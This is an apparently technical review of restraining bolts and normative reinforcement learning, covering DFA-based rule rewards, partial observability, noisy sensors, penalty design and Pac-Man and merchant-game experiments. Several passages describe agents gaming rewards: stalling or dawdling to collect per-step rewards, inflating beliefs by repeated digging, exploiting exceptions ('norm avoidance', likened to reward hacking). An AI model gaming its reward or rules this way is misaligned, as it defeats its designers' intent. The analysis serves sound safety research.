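Let s be the agent's state, q the DFA states, ℓ the current fluents and a the action, with primes for the next step. The proof first assumes that s, ℓ and a fix the probabilities of s′ and ℓ′, which gives an ordinary MDP with states (q, s, ℓ). To drop ℓ from this MDP, it needs three further claims:

- An agent that cannot see ℓ loses nothing by forgetting its history and using only the latest q and s.
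- The reward for a move does not depend on ℓ once q′, s, a and s′ are known. This is true by construction.
- The current fluents are unnecessary for predicting the next step: P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

If all three were true, a state would have the same value whatever the hidden fluents were.

The last claim is the crucial one, and the only reason De Giacomo and colleagues give for it is that q and ℓ′ are enough to determine q′. To see what this reason covers, split the probability into two factors:

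P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′ | q, ℓ′) × P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

The factor for the DFA's move, P(q′ | q, ℓ′), does not contain ℓ, but the factor for the world's move, P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a), does, and nothing in the proof removes it. The current fluents help to predict the next ones. For example, a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor when the robot hands over the drink.

The right-hand side of the claimed equation is not even well defined in general, because removing ℓ requires averaging over its possible values, and the weights can depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the robot can fetch a guest from the terrace, where 10% of the guests are minors, or from the garden, where 60% are. Once it is back at the bar, q and s may be the same in both cases, but serving alcohol is six times as risky with a guest from the garden, so no single probability is correct for both.

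Adding fluents until the first assumption holds does not help with the equation, because the agent cannot see the added fluents and each one may affect what happens next.

### A guest of unknown age

In a small example, the robot opens the door to one guest, who is a minor with probability 0.3. The robot cannot tell whether the guest is a minor. It serves one drink, and the episode ends. The robot gets a reward of 10 for serving alcohol and 6 for serving a soft drink, and the bolt adds a reward of r at the end if no minor received alcohol. The rule is G(alcohol → ¬minor), so the DFA is in the same state for both kinds of guest until the robot serves the drink. The example uses γ = 1 because discounting does not affect the argument.

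| Policy | Expected return | With r = 10 | With r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol for everyone | 10 + 0.7r | 17 | 24 |
| Soft drinks for everyone | 6 + r | 16 | 26 |
| Alcohol for adults only | 8.8 + r | 18.8 | 28.8 |

The robot cannot follow the policy in the last row, because that policy requires knowing the guest's age. Of the other two, soft drinks for everyone is better when 0.3r > 4, that is, when r is greater than about 13.3.

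With r = 10, the robot's best policy is to serve everyone alcohol, which breaks the rule at 30% of parties. Just before it serves the drink, the expected return is 10 if the guest is a minor and 20 if an adult. The robot's state and the DFA state are the same in both cases, so according to the proof these two values should be equal.

With r = 20, the robot obeys the rule by serving everyone soft drinks. It earns 2.8 less than an agent that can tell guests apart, and the adults get no wine. An agent that could see ages would obey whenever r exceeded 4, because a soft drink would then be the better choice for a minor. When r is between 4 and 13.3, the robot breaks the rule only because it cannot see whom it is serving.

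The loss of 2.8 is consistent with the theorem, which compares the learned policy only with other policies that cannot see the fluents. Among those, serving everyone soft drinks is best when r = 20. In the 2018 version, De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may exclude policies with a higher reward. The example does, however, refute both the equation in the proof and the more generous reading that a bolt makes up for whatever the agent cannot perceive.

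### A cue that the robot sees only once

A slight change to the party does refute the theorem. Suppose minors get a red wristband at the door and adults get a green one. The robot sees the wristband when the guest comes in, but a sleeve covers it by the time the guest reaches the bar. The robot's state and the DFA state at the bar are therefore the same for minors and adults.

A robot that remembers the colour can serve alcohol to adults only and earn 8.8 + r. With r = 20, that is 28.8. A robot that chooses using only its current state and the DFA state has to treat all guests alike, so it can earn at most 26. Randomising does not help, because it gives an average of 24 and 26.

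The theorem's definition of a solution allows policies that use the whole history of agent states and DFA states. The policy with memory is therefore a legitimate solution, but learning on the smaller MDP cannot find it. The claim that the agent loses nothing by forgetting its history fails here. It is correct for an agent that sees the complete state (q, s, ℓ), but if part of the state is hidden, the history may contain clues about it. This is the standard situation in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent's observations need not reveal the full state.

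An unreliable cue can make the robot more useful but also more likely to break the rule. Suppose the robot glimpses the guest's face instead of seeing a wristband, and that 90% of minors and 10% of adults look young. A guest who does not look young is a minor with probability 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%. With r = 20, serving such a guest alcohol lowers the expected bolt reward by only about 0.9, while alcohol earns 4 more than a soft drink. The best policy is therefore to serve alcohol to everyone who does not look young, for an expected return of about 28.0. This robot breaks the rule at 3% of parties, whereas the robot with no cue never breaks it.

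An agent with a recurrent network could learn to remember the wristband, but the theorem was appealing because a standard algorithm would need no memory beyond the DFA states.

### When the theorem holds

The proof can be repaired by adding a condition: the agent's state, its action and the DFA states must carry everything that matters for predicting what the fluents will do to the rule and to the agent. Formally,

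P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) must be the same for every ℓ that can occur together with q and s.

This condition is weaker than the equation in the proof because it allows ℓ to affect later fluents, as long as those fluents never affect the agent's state or the DFA states. The repaired argument works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the expected reward depends only on q, s and a. One step earlier, the expected return consists of the next reward and the value of the next state, and neither depends on the hidden fluents. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so under this condition an agent that saw all the fluents could not do better.

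The theorem as stated requires only that the agent's history adds nothing to q and s for predicting q′ and s′. The party without wristbands satisfies this weaker condition, since the chance that the guest is a minor is 0.3 whatever the robot has seen before. The learned policy is then the best available to an agent with those sensors, but an agent with better sensors could still outperform it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar condition for reward machines. Adding a machine state to the agent's observation makes the environment Markovian if that state is "perfect". A DFA built from a formula need not be perfect in this sense, since it keeps only the information needed to evaluate the formula.

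The closest published theorem also concerns reward machines. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) proves that hiding the true labels (here called fluents) from an agent does not change its optimal behaviour if the agent observes the full state of the environment, but may change it if the agent observes only part of the state. The agent in that paper does not receive the machine's state either, so it has less information than an agent with a bolt. The result still supports the same conclusion, that learning under a rule about unseen facts is in general a POMDP.

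### Seating plans and hidden bricks

The original party experiment meets the condition because the guests had fixed seats. The robot's position therefore determined whom it was serving, and the DFA states recorded what each guest had already received. The position and DFA states together were enough to predict every relevant fluent, so the repaired theorem applies.

If the guests chose new seats for each party, the condition would fail, but the robot might be able to compensate. Snacks are harmless for guests of any age, and delivering one changes the DFA state differently depending on whether Anna or Bob receives it. A robot that can still see which table has the snack could therefore learn to serve snacks first and use the bolt's response to find out who is sitting where before it fetches the drinks.

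A designer can get the same effect on purpose by rewriting the formula. In the one-guest example, consider the rule

minor → G¬alcohol

evaluated from the step at which the guest comes in. The guest's age does not change during the party, so this formula and G(alcohol → ¬minor) give the same verdict on every episode that can occur. But their DFAs differ. To check the new formula, the DFA has to remember from the first step whether the guest is a minor, so it goes into one state for minors and another for adults. The robot receives that state before it serves the drink, and it can earn the full 8.8 + r. Two rules that amount to the same thing in practice can thus give the agent very different information. (A host who wants to keep the guests' ages from the robot should prefer the original formula.)

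Breakout does not meet the condition, because the agent cannot see the bricks, and whether the ball bounces or keeps going depends on whether a brick is in its path. The DFA state shows how many columns the agent has completed in order, but not which bricks remain in the other columns. Breakout also fails the weaker condition, because an agent that remembered where the ball had bounced could work out which bricks were gone.

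Not seeing the bricks probably limits the two Breakout agents to different degrees. For the agent that can fire straight up, firing at the current column until the DFA state changes is a good plan whichever bricks are left, so seeing them would add little. The agent that can only bounce the ball has to aim, and a gap in the wall changes where the ball goes next. It still learned to clear the columns in order, but that doesn't show its policy was optimal.

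Rewriting the formula would not solve this problem well. If the fluents recorded only the moment the ball hits each brick, the DFA would have to track which bricks were gone. For the 20-brick wall, it would need more than 800,000 states. The agent would then have the information it lacked, but it would have to explore the state space that the bolt was meant to help it avoid.

### When the bolt's own sensors make mistakes

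So far the bolt has made no errors, as the theorem requires. In practice its sensors will make some, and random errors weaken the incentive to obey. If the bolt fails to detect one minor in five, a robot that serves everyone alcohol still breaks the rule at 30% of parties but loses the bolt's reward at only 24% of them. The value of r at which the robot switches to soft drinks rises from 13.3 to about 16.7.

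A larger reward can make up for the bolt's random mistakes, but not for its systematic ones. Suppose the bolt always classifies tall teenagers as adults, and the robot can see how tall a guest is. Serving a tall teenager alcohol earns 10 + r and serving them a soft drink earns 6 + r, so the robot will learn to serve the alcohol however large r is.

Verma and colleagues built a restraining bolt for noisy perception. The bolt receives images, and a separate classifier estimates the probability that each fluent is true. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as true, and the DFA moves accordingly. If the probability is no higher than 0.9, the bolt also subtracts a fixed penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty is usually smaller than the reward for satisfying the formula, so an agent still gains by obeying in a way that the bolt can barely detect, but it gains more by obeying in a way that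 is easy to detect. Verma and colleagues apply the penalty outside the DFA because splitting each fluent into "high confidence" and "low confidence" versions inside it would have increased the number of transitions exponentially.

The experiments used a grid of 6 × 6 cells with four rules about edges and corners. The agents, which also saw images, followed the rule in all eight reported combinations of rule and learning algorithm. In the most informative case, the agent could choose between visiting the top-right and the bottom-left corner. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, so going there always incurred a penalty. The agent went to the top-right corner, although the formula rewarded both equally. The agent failed to learn Breakout at all, so that experiment provides no evidence about how the method performs there.

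The evidence is also weak because Verma and colleagues checked compliance by watching the agents, and because one of their formulas does not match its description. They translate "visit the top-right corner only once" as F(t ∧ X¬Ft), where t means that the agent is in that corner. An agent that visits the corner five times satisfies this formula on its last visit, unless it ends the episode there. The intended rule is Ft ∧ ¬F(t ∧ XFt), which has the same form as the rule that Anna gets exactly one drink.

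The penalty also applies only to fluents that count as true, so the agent is penalized for a fluent with a probability of 0.6 but not for one with a probability of 0.45, which counts as false. This is sensible for a goal such as reaching a corner but risky for a prohibition. If the classifier puts the probability that a guest is a minor at 0.45, the bolt treats the guest as an adult and lets the robot serve wine without penalty.

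### Beliefs instead of verdicts

A bolt that is unsure about the fluents could send the agent a probability for each DFA state instead of a single state. Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate where a reward machine stands when the labels are uncertain:

- The naive method takes the most likely label at each step and moves the machine as if it were correct.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and updates all of them at every step, treating each new label as independent of the earlier ones.
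- Temporal dependency modelling trains a predictor to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history.

Independent updating has a serious flaw, although it seems like an obvious improvement on the naive method. In an example from Li and colleagues, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot believes that a certain cell contains gold with probability 0.3, so after one dig there, the estimated probability that it has gold is 0.3. A second dig in the same cell raises the estimate to 0.51, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so digging there again should not change the estimate. When Li and colleagues trained agents with this method, the robot dug in the same cell over and over to increase its belief that it had gold.

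The agent behaved similarly in the other environments. In a driving task, it had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the traffic light when it reversed into the junction. Under the naive method, it often reversed through the red light. In a cleaning task with independent updating, the agent often waited in the hall without entering the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done gradually rose. A bolt that examined the same guest's face in every video frame and treated the frames as independent evidence could become overconfident in the same way.

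Averaged over eight runs in four fairly small environments, the trained predictor performed about as well as an agent with access to the true labels, while an agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. Li and colleagues also prove that, even with ideal underlying models, only this one of the three methods can recover the correct probabilities in every partially observable environment. However, the predictor works for only one particular machine, so a host could no longer attach a bolt with a new rule to the same sensors without new training data labelled with the true machine states. The agents also received correct rewards throughout training, which a bolt with faulty sensors could not provide.

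*RLAF* (2025), which derives training feedback from an automaton, takes the idea of beliefs further. Its extension to partial observability gives the agent what it observes, its beliefs about what it does not observe, the known part of the DFA state, and a confidence level for the unknown part.

### How much noise a rule can tolerate

Even a very accurate sensor can leave a lot of doubt about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there is none. When it reports a machine, the probability that one is there is

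0.99 × (2/108) / (0.99 × (2/108) + 0.01 × (106/108)) ≈ 0.65.

False alarms from the 106 empty cells account for the rest. This makes fixed thresholds fragile. In a test with sensors whose detections were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

Parac and colleagues use independent belief updating, and their method learns the reward machine itself from noisy episodes. They assume that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode succeeded or failed, for example because a human supervisor reports it. With sensor confidence of 100% and 90%, their agents solved all three office tasks about as well as agents with a correct handmade machine. An older method that ignored noise did well on these tasks with perfect sensors but did worse once the sensors made errors. In most of these experiments,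 sensor errors were independent from one step to the next, which suits independent updating. With trained classifiers instead, even the agents with the handmade machine did not reach the best performance, possibly because a classifier tends to repeat its mistake whenever it sees the same thing.

When confidence was 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of error-free examples, which become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows.

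Long episodes cause trouble even for a short rule, because some DFA states can never be left. Once the DFA for "no alcohol for minors" registers a violation, nothing later can undo it. If the bolt's sensors raise a false alarm on one step in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm over a party of 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At those parties, the robot would lose its reward without having done anything wrong, and the bolt would then give it no reason to keep the rule for the rest of the evening.

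## Rewarding compliance or punishing violation

The robot has no reason to keep the rule for the rest of the party after a real breach, just as after a false alarm. Laws and social rules work differently, because people who have broken one still have duties. Researchers at TU Wien redesigned the restraining bolt for such rules, which they call norms, and replaced its rewards with penalties.

### How norms differ from other constraints

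The norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and the relevant permissions are exceptions to obligations or prohibitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law, in which drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Both the prohibition and its exception are conditional. An automated car also needs definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe".

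Drivers can run a red light, and traffic law remains in force when they do. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) considers this the main difference between norms and other constraints. A breach puts someone in an illegal situation, but it does not make the set of norms inconsistent. It can also create a further duty, such as paying compensation, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation.

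Governatori illustrates all this with a fictional privacy act:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Anyone who collects it illegally is excused if they destroy it before looking at it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

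### Why no formula means "ought"

Governatori tried to write the act in LTL, with G ("always") for prohibitions and F ("eventually") for permissions. F seems natural for permissions because Fp is the negation of G¬p, just as a permission is the absence of a prohibition. Let A mean collecting personal information and D collecting medical information. One of the formulas was G¬A → G¬D, meant to express that D is forbidden whenever A is. In the company's case A happens, so G¬A is false and the formula is true whatever the company does with medical information. The other formulas are also true, so the illegal episode counts as compliant.

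Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Their own formulas sort every trace into one of three groups:

| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant (breach excused) | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
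| In violation | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

The company's trace correctly falls into the last group. Governatori had already conceded that only one particular formalisation failed. The remaining objection is that a person has to work out which norms apply in which situations before anyone can write such formulas, and LTL does not help with that work.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni separate two questions that this debate had mixed up: whether LTL can have an operator that means "ought", and whether a formula can pick out the traces that comply with a norm. They prove that LTL cannot have such an operator.

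Suppose an operator O(p, q), meaning "p is obligatory when q", were true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation, ¬O(p, q), would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it. Both O(p, q) and ¬O(p, q) would therefore be true of any trace that complies with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

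The proof assumes that compliance and truth coincide for both permissions and obligations, although the claim it is meant to refute mentions only obligations. An operator that lacks this property for permissions could still exist, but its negation would not behave like "not obligatory". The argument does not depend on traces being infinite, so it also applies to LTLf.

The formula G(q → p) is true of exactly the traces that contain no breach of the obligation "p is obligatory when q". Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification. It describes obedient behaviour, but the fact that this behaviour is owed to someone has to come from outside the logic.

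### Duties that begin with a breach

A single compliance specification cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The standard example is the "gentle murder" pair of norms: you ought not to kill, and if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a formula requiring full compliance with both norms is equivalent to "never kill", so it gives no guidance to an agent that has already killed. A formula for weak compliance, which allows a breach if the agent fulfils the resulting duty, is equivalent in this example to "if you kill, kill gently", so it allows the agent to kill any number of times as long as it does so gently.

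They demonstrated the problem in a small game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and takes them to a market. Bandits attack in dangerous cells, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. The norms require it to avoid dangerous cells and, if it is in one anyway, to hand over its goods. Full compliance meant never being in danger, and every route from home led through a dangerous cell, so the merchant could not set out. Under weak compliance, the best path went through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them.

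A restraining bolt has an advantage here because it accepts a list of formulas with a separate reward for each, so an agent that has broken one norm can still gain or lose reward under another.

### How paying for compliance leads to stalling

The ordinary bolt has a different problem with conditional norms. G(q → p) is true as long as q has never happened, which is the vacuous satisfaction that Bacchiani observed in FrozenLake. The bolt therefore rewards the agent at every step until the first violation, even when the norm does not apply. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained agents this way, and the agents got stuck in cycles that prolonged the episode and increased their reward.

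They explain the effect with a small version of the merchant game. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. It starts in a dangerous cell. If it fights its way out, it reaches a rock at step 2, a tree at step 4 and the market at step 10. Trying to escape always fails, and after 15 attempts the merchant loses 50 points and the episode is over. The bolt pays r for

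G(at tree → ¬extract),

which forbids cutting wood. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies. With γ = 0.9, their formulas give these values:

| Policy | Value | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: sell only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) | 75.4 + 6.51r |
| Break the rule: sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ | 143.0 + 5.86r |
| Stall: keep trying to escape | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ | −10.3 + 7.94r |

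Obeying beats breaking the rule if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14.

Obeying beats stalling if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 59.99.

No r meets both conditions. If the discount factor were lowered to γ = 0.8, any r between about 77 and 123 would meet both. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned γ for the merchant's main task.

However, the second row of the calculation mistakenly has the merchant lose r only once, at the step where it cuts the tree. Under the paper's definition of the bolt, the DFA for this formula never accepts again after a breach, so the merchant also loses every later reward of r. The correct value is 143.0 + 3.44r, which means that obeying the rule beats breaking it whenever r is above about 22.0. Any r between 22.0 and 59.99 now seems to work.

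It still doesn't, because the comparison leaves out a fourth policy. The merchant can waste 14 turns on hopeless escapes, then fight, obey the rule and sell its ore. With r = 40, obeying promptly is worth about 336 and giving up the task is worth 307, but dawdling and then obeying is worth 385. In general, each wasted turn earns r and delays everything else, so dawdling is better once r/(1 − γ) exceeds the value of obeying promptly. Here that happens when r is above about 21.6. The 2024 paper's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, but only narrowly, because the merchant starts to dawdle just before r is large enough to make it obey. With other prices or distances, a workable range of r could exist.

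### Paying only at the end

In this example, a designer can avoid rewarding idle steps by rewarding φ ∧ F Done, which is true only once the episode is over. Suppose the merchant receives r together with its income at the market. Obeying is then worth 75.4 + 0.349r, while breaking the rule is worth 143.0 and earns nothing from the bolt, so obeying is better when r is above about 194. Wasting turns only delays the bonus, and stalling until the bandits win is worse than obeying for every positive r.

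Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) note in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* that a reward for complete traces comes as a "surprise" at the final action, although reward shaping can give the agent some guidance before then.

Discounting also weakens a distant bonus. If the gain from a breach comes 200 steps before the end, the bonus needed to offset it is about 1.4 billion times as large as the gain when γ = 0.9, but only about 22% larger than the gain when γ = 0.999, as in the original bolt experiments.

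The incentive to prolong an episode can also become an incentive to end it early. Suppose the bandits win after three failed escapes instead of 15, and that their win also makes *Done* true. Losing quickly then earns 0.729(r − 50), because the merchant has cut no trees. For r above about 294, that is more than the merchant earns by walking to the market. The designer would have to define *Done* so that only reaching the market counts.

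Finally, the bonus is all or nothing. A merchant that has cut one tree has lost it and can cut the rest for free.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues instead proposed the normative restraining bolt. It consists of formulas that become true when the agent breaks a norm, each with a negative reward:

⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩, with every rᵢ > 0.

The function L determines which fluents are true in a state. Each ψᵢ is a violation specification, most simply the negation of the compliance specification. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced "ought" to ordinary necessity by defining an act as obligatory if failing to do it necessarily leads to a sanction. The bolt makes the sanction a numerical penalty. The agent now maximises its own reward minus the penalties, and the bolt gives it neither reward nor penalty for steps at which no norm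 applies.

In the small merchant example, a penalty p at the moment of cutting the tree makes obedience better than the breach if p exceeds 103.14, the same bound as in the original calculation. The penalty has no upper bound because stalling no longer earns anything.

Suppose the bolt gives a reward of r at every step without a breach and recovers after each breach, as the 2024 calculation assumes. This is the same as giving r at every step and subtracting r for each breach. If all episodes have the same length, the constant reward cannot affect which policy is best, so rewards and penalties lead to the same behaviour. Their effects differ only when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

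Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three types of obligation by their timing. A punctual obligation applies at the moment its condition is true. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true from a trigger until a deadline. An achievement obligation requires the agent to make something true at least once before the deadline.

| Type | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
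| Punctual | At a red light, stop | F(trigger ∧ ¬duty) |
| Maintenance | Once the guests arrive, keep the door unlocked until they leave | F(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬duty)) |
| Achievement | Once a guest orders, serve them before the kitchen closes | F(trigger ∧ (¬duty U deadline)) |

The achievement formula has a loophole on finite traces because it becomes true only if the deadline arrives during the episode. A robot that ends the party before the kitchen closes doesn't break the norm, even if it has served nobody. To prevent this, the designer has to make the end of the episode count as a deadline.

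The DFAs in this version read the agent's action as well as the state. The 2022 paper had to describe actions by their effects, for example "cutting wood" as a move from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. That description also covers walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains wood, so the formula would have forbidden a step in which the agent cut no wood.

### Exceptions as refunds

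A permission enters the bolt as a positive reward that cancels a penalty. In one case study, the merchant may not cut wood, except when it is carrying none. The bolt contains two pairs:

- F(at tree ∧ extract), with a reward of −100
- F(at tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood), with a reward of +100

When the merchant cuts its first tree, both formulas become true and the rewards add up to zero. When it cuts another while carrying wood, only the penalty applies.

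This treatment works as long as the two numbers are equal. If the refund were larger, the bolt would reward the merchant for using a permission. The agent may also control the condition for the exception. A merchant that drops its wood may legally cut another tree, because it is no longer carrying any. In this game it has little reason to do so, since it loses points for unloading anywhere except the market. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses "norm avoidance" for the general problem of an agent gaming the norms and learning behaviour that the designer did not intend, and compares it to reward hacking.

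### Resetting the automaton

Every violation formula in the table begins with F, so once it is true, it stays true. Without a correction, the bolt would apply the penalty at every remaining step, whatever the agent did. A second breach would add no further penalty, and the agent would gain by ending the episode quickly. The refund would also fail. After one permitted tree, both DFAs would stay in their accepting states, so −100 and +100 would cancel at every step and any further trees would add no net penalty.

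Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the DFA after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, the DFA returns to its initial state, so the agent receives one penalty and the norm can apply again. For maintenance obligations, the DFA returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. If the robot locks the door while the guests are inside, it receives a penalty at every step until it unlocks the door.

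The rule for maintenance obligations misses one case. If the door is already locked when the guests arrive, the obligation is triggered and violated in the same step, so the state just before the violation is one in which the obligation has not yet begun. The robot is penalized once, the DFA returns to that state, and the door can stay locked without further penalty. Replacing the momentary trigger with a lasting condition, such as "guests are inside", fixes this.

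A DFA with resets also no longer accepts exactly the traces that satisfy its formula, so the equivalence theorem for formulas does not cover it. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds the resets into the transition function of the product MDP and analyses that process directly. Punctual norms can be handled more simply within the logic. The formula F(trigger ∧ ¬duty ∧ Last) is true of a partial trace only if the breach occurs at the last step, so the formula's DFA needs no reset.

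### Three case studies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the 2024 bolt on a larger map of the merchant game. They trained the agent with Q-learning for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

| Norms | Penalties and refunds | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous cells; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | 5 for entering; 120 for not handing over the goods | Hands over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and goes round the second |
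| Cut no wood, except when carrying none | 100 for cutting; refund of 100 under the exception | Cuts exactly one tree |
| After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | 50 for being late | Takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The first study addresses the problem that a single formula could not solve in 2022. The merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering the first dangerous area but can still avoid the penalty of 120, so it has a reason to fulfil the second duty after breaking the first. Resets matter here too, as Neufeld and colleagues note that without them the merchant would have walked into the second area because it would have been penalised either way.

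These results show that the bolt can produce the intended behaviour, but the paper presents one path per set of norms on one small map and reports no violation rates. In the first study, Neufeld and colleagues also aided the result by configuring the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market.

In the 2025 paper, a merchant with only the ban on dangerous cells was placed on a map where every route to the market led through danger, and it circled near its home until time ran out. Penalties can therefore cause stalling too, though for a different reason. Under the ordinary bolt, the merchant stalled even though it could have finished its task legally, whereas here it had no legal way to finish and the norm required it to stay at home. If the designer would rather have the merchant break the ban than abandon the trip, the penalty has to be smaller or another norm has to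 outweigh it.

### Tests in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They trained deep neural networks to play Pac-Man, in which eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points, and compared two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. Each result below is an average over 20 separately trained agents, with 10,000 games per agent.

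Penalizing agents for breaking a simple ban on eating ghosts reduced the number they ate from about 3.7 per game to fewer than 0.01. The penalized agents also scored lower on average than agents without norms, at 869 compared with about 1,490 for DQN and 839 compared with 1,498 for PPO.

When an exception allowed agents to eat blue ghosts, DQN agents ate 1.9 of them per game and almost no others. PPO agents also obeyed the ban on other ghosts, but they ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.8 without norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. The exception only offsets the penalty for a permitted act, so an agent that cannot recognise when it applies does best to avoid the act.

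To test a deadline, the researchers required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The share of games in which the agent missed the deadline fell from 73% to 6% with PPO and from 65% to 12% with DQN. In another test, they combined this duty with the ban on eating ghosts and a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for one turn after eating one. The PPO agents ate about 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the one required by the deadline, and failed to stand still about three times in 1,000 games.

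Agents that learned from images of the screen could follow either the ban or the deadline, but failed to learn good policies when the two conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost comes at once, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, many moves after the decisions that caused it. A violation formula with a deadline therefore shares some of the disadvantage of a reward at the end of the episode.

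In the 2024 merchant studies, Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, as designers of the original bolt did with its rewards. The values that work depend on what else the agent can earn. In the small merchant example, a penalty of 104 is enough to protect the tree. If the market paid 200 points for wood instead of 100, the merchant would cut the tree despite that penalty, and the designer would need one above 156.

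## How large the penalties must be, and which norm comes first

The penalty a norm needs depends on how much reward the agent could get by breaking it, so a penalty that works on one map may fail on another. A designer with several norms also has to decide which one the merchant should break when it can't obey them all, and then find penalties that produce that result.

### A penalty for the worst case

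One option is a penalty so large that no ordinary rewards could make up for it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a finite penalty of this kind exists, provided that an agent already bound to fail does so within a limited time. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for environments where every episode ends in either a goal or a disaster. The penalty for disaster is large enough if it exceeds

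(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D is the largest number of steps that any policy needs, on average, to end the episode. C is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of avoiding disaster. Over D steps, the ordinary rewards of two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min) × D, while the less safe policy raises the chance of the penalty by at least C. A penalty larger than (R_max − R_min) × D / C therefore always outweighs the gain.

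In the smallest example, the agent loses 1 point per step, a disaster is one step away and the goal is two steps away. If the agent loses only the usual 1 point for reaching the disaster, it heads straight there to save a step. With a penalty above 2, it goes to the goal. The formula also gives 2, since D = 2 and C = 1.

As the environment becomes more random, C shrinks and the necessary penalty grows. In a grid world with lava, agents that estimated the penalty during training settled on larger values when their moves slipped more often. Penalties larger than necessary slowed training. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalties make updates in deep reinforcement learning noisier and can lead to overly cautious behaviour.

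The theorem in *ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. This can't be right in general, because if the goal were one step away and the disaster two, the agent would avoid the disaster with no extra penalty. The formula gives a penalty sufficient for every task with rewards in the given range, which may be much more than a particular task needs. The formula also covers only disasters that end the episode, whereas the episode continues after a merchant cuts down a tree, and the merchant may cut down another.

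### Ranking the norms

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) compute penalties for a particular environment and set of norms. They treat the problem as multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions. Each norm gets its own reward function, which gives −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy for a norm is the negative of the expected discounted number of violations. The merchant's ordinary income is another objective.

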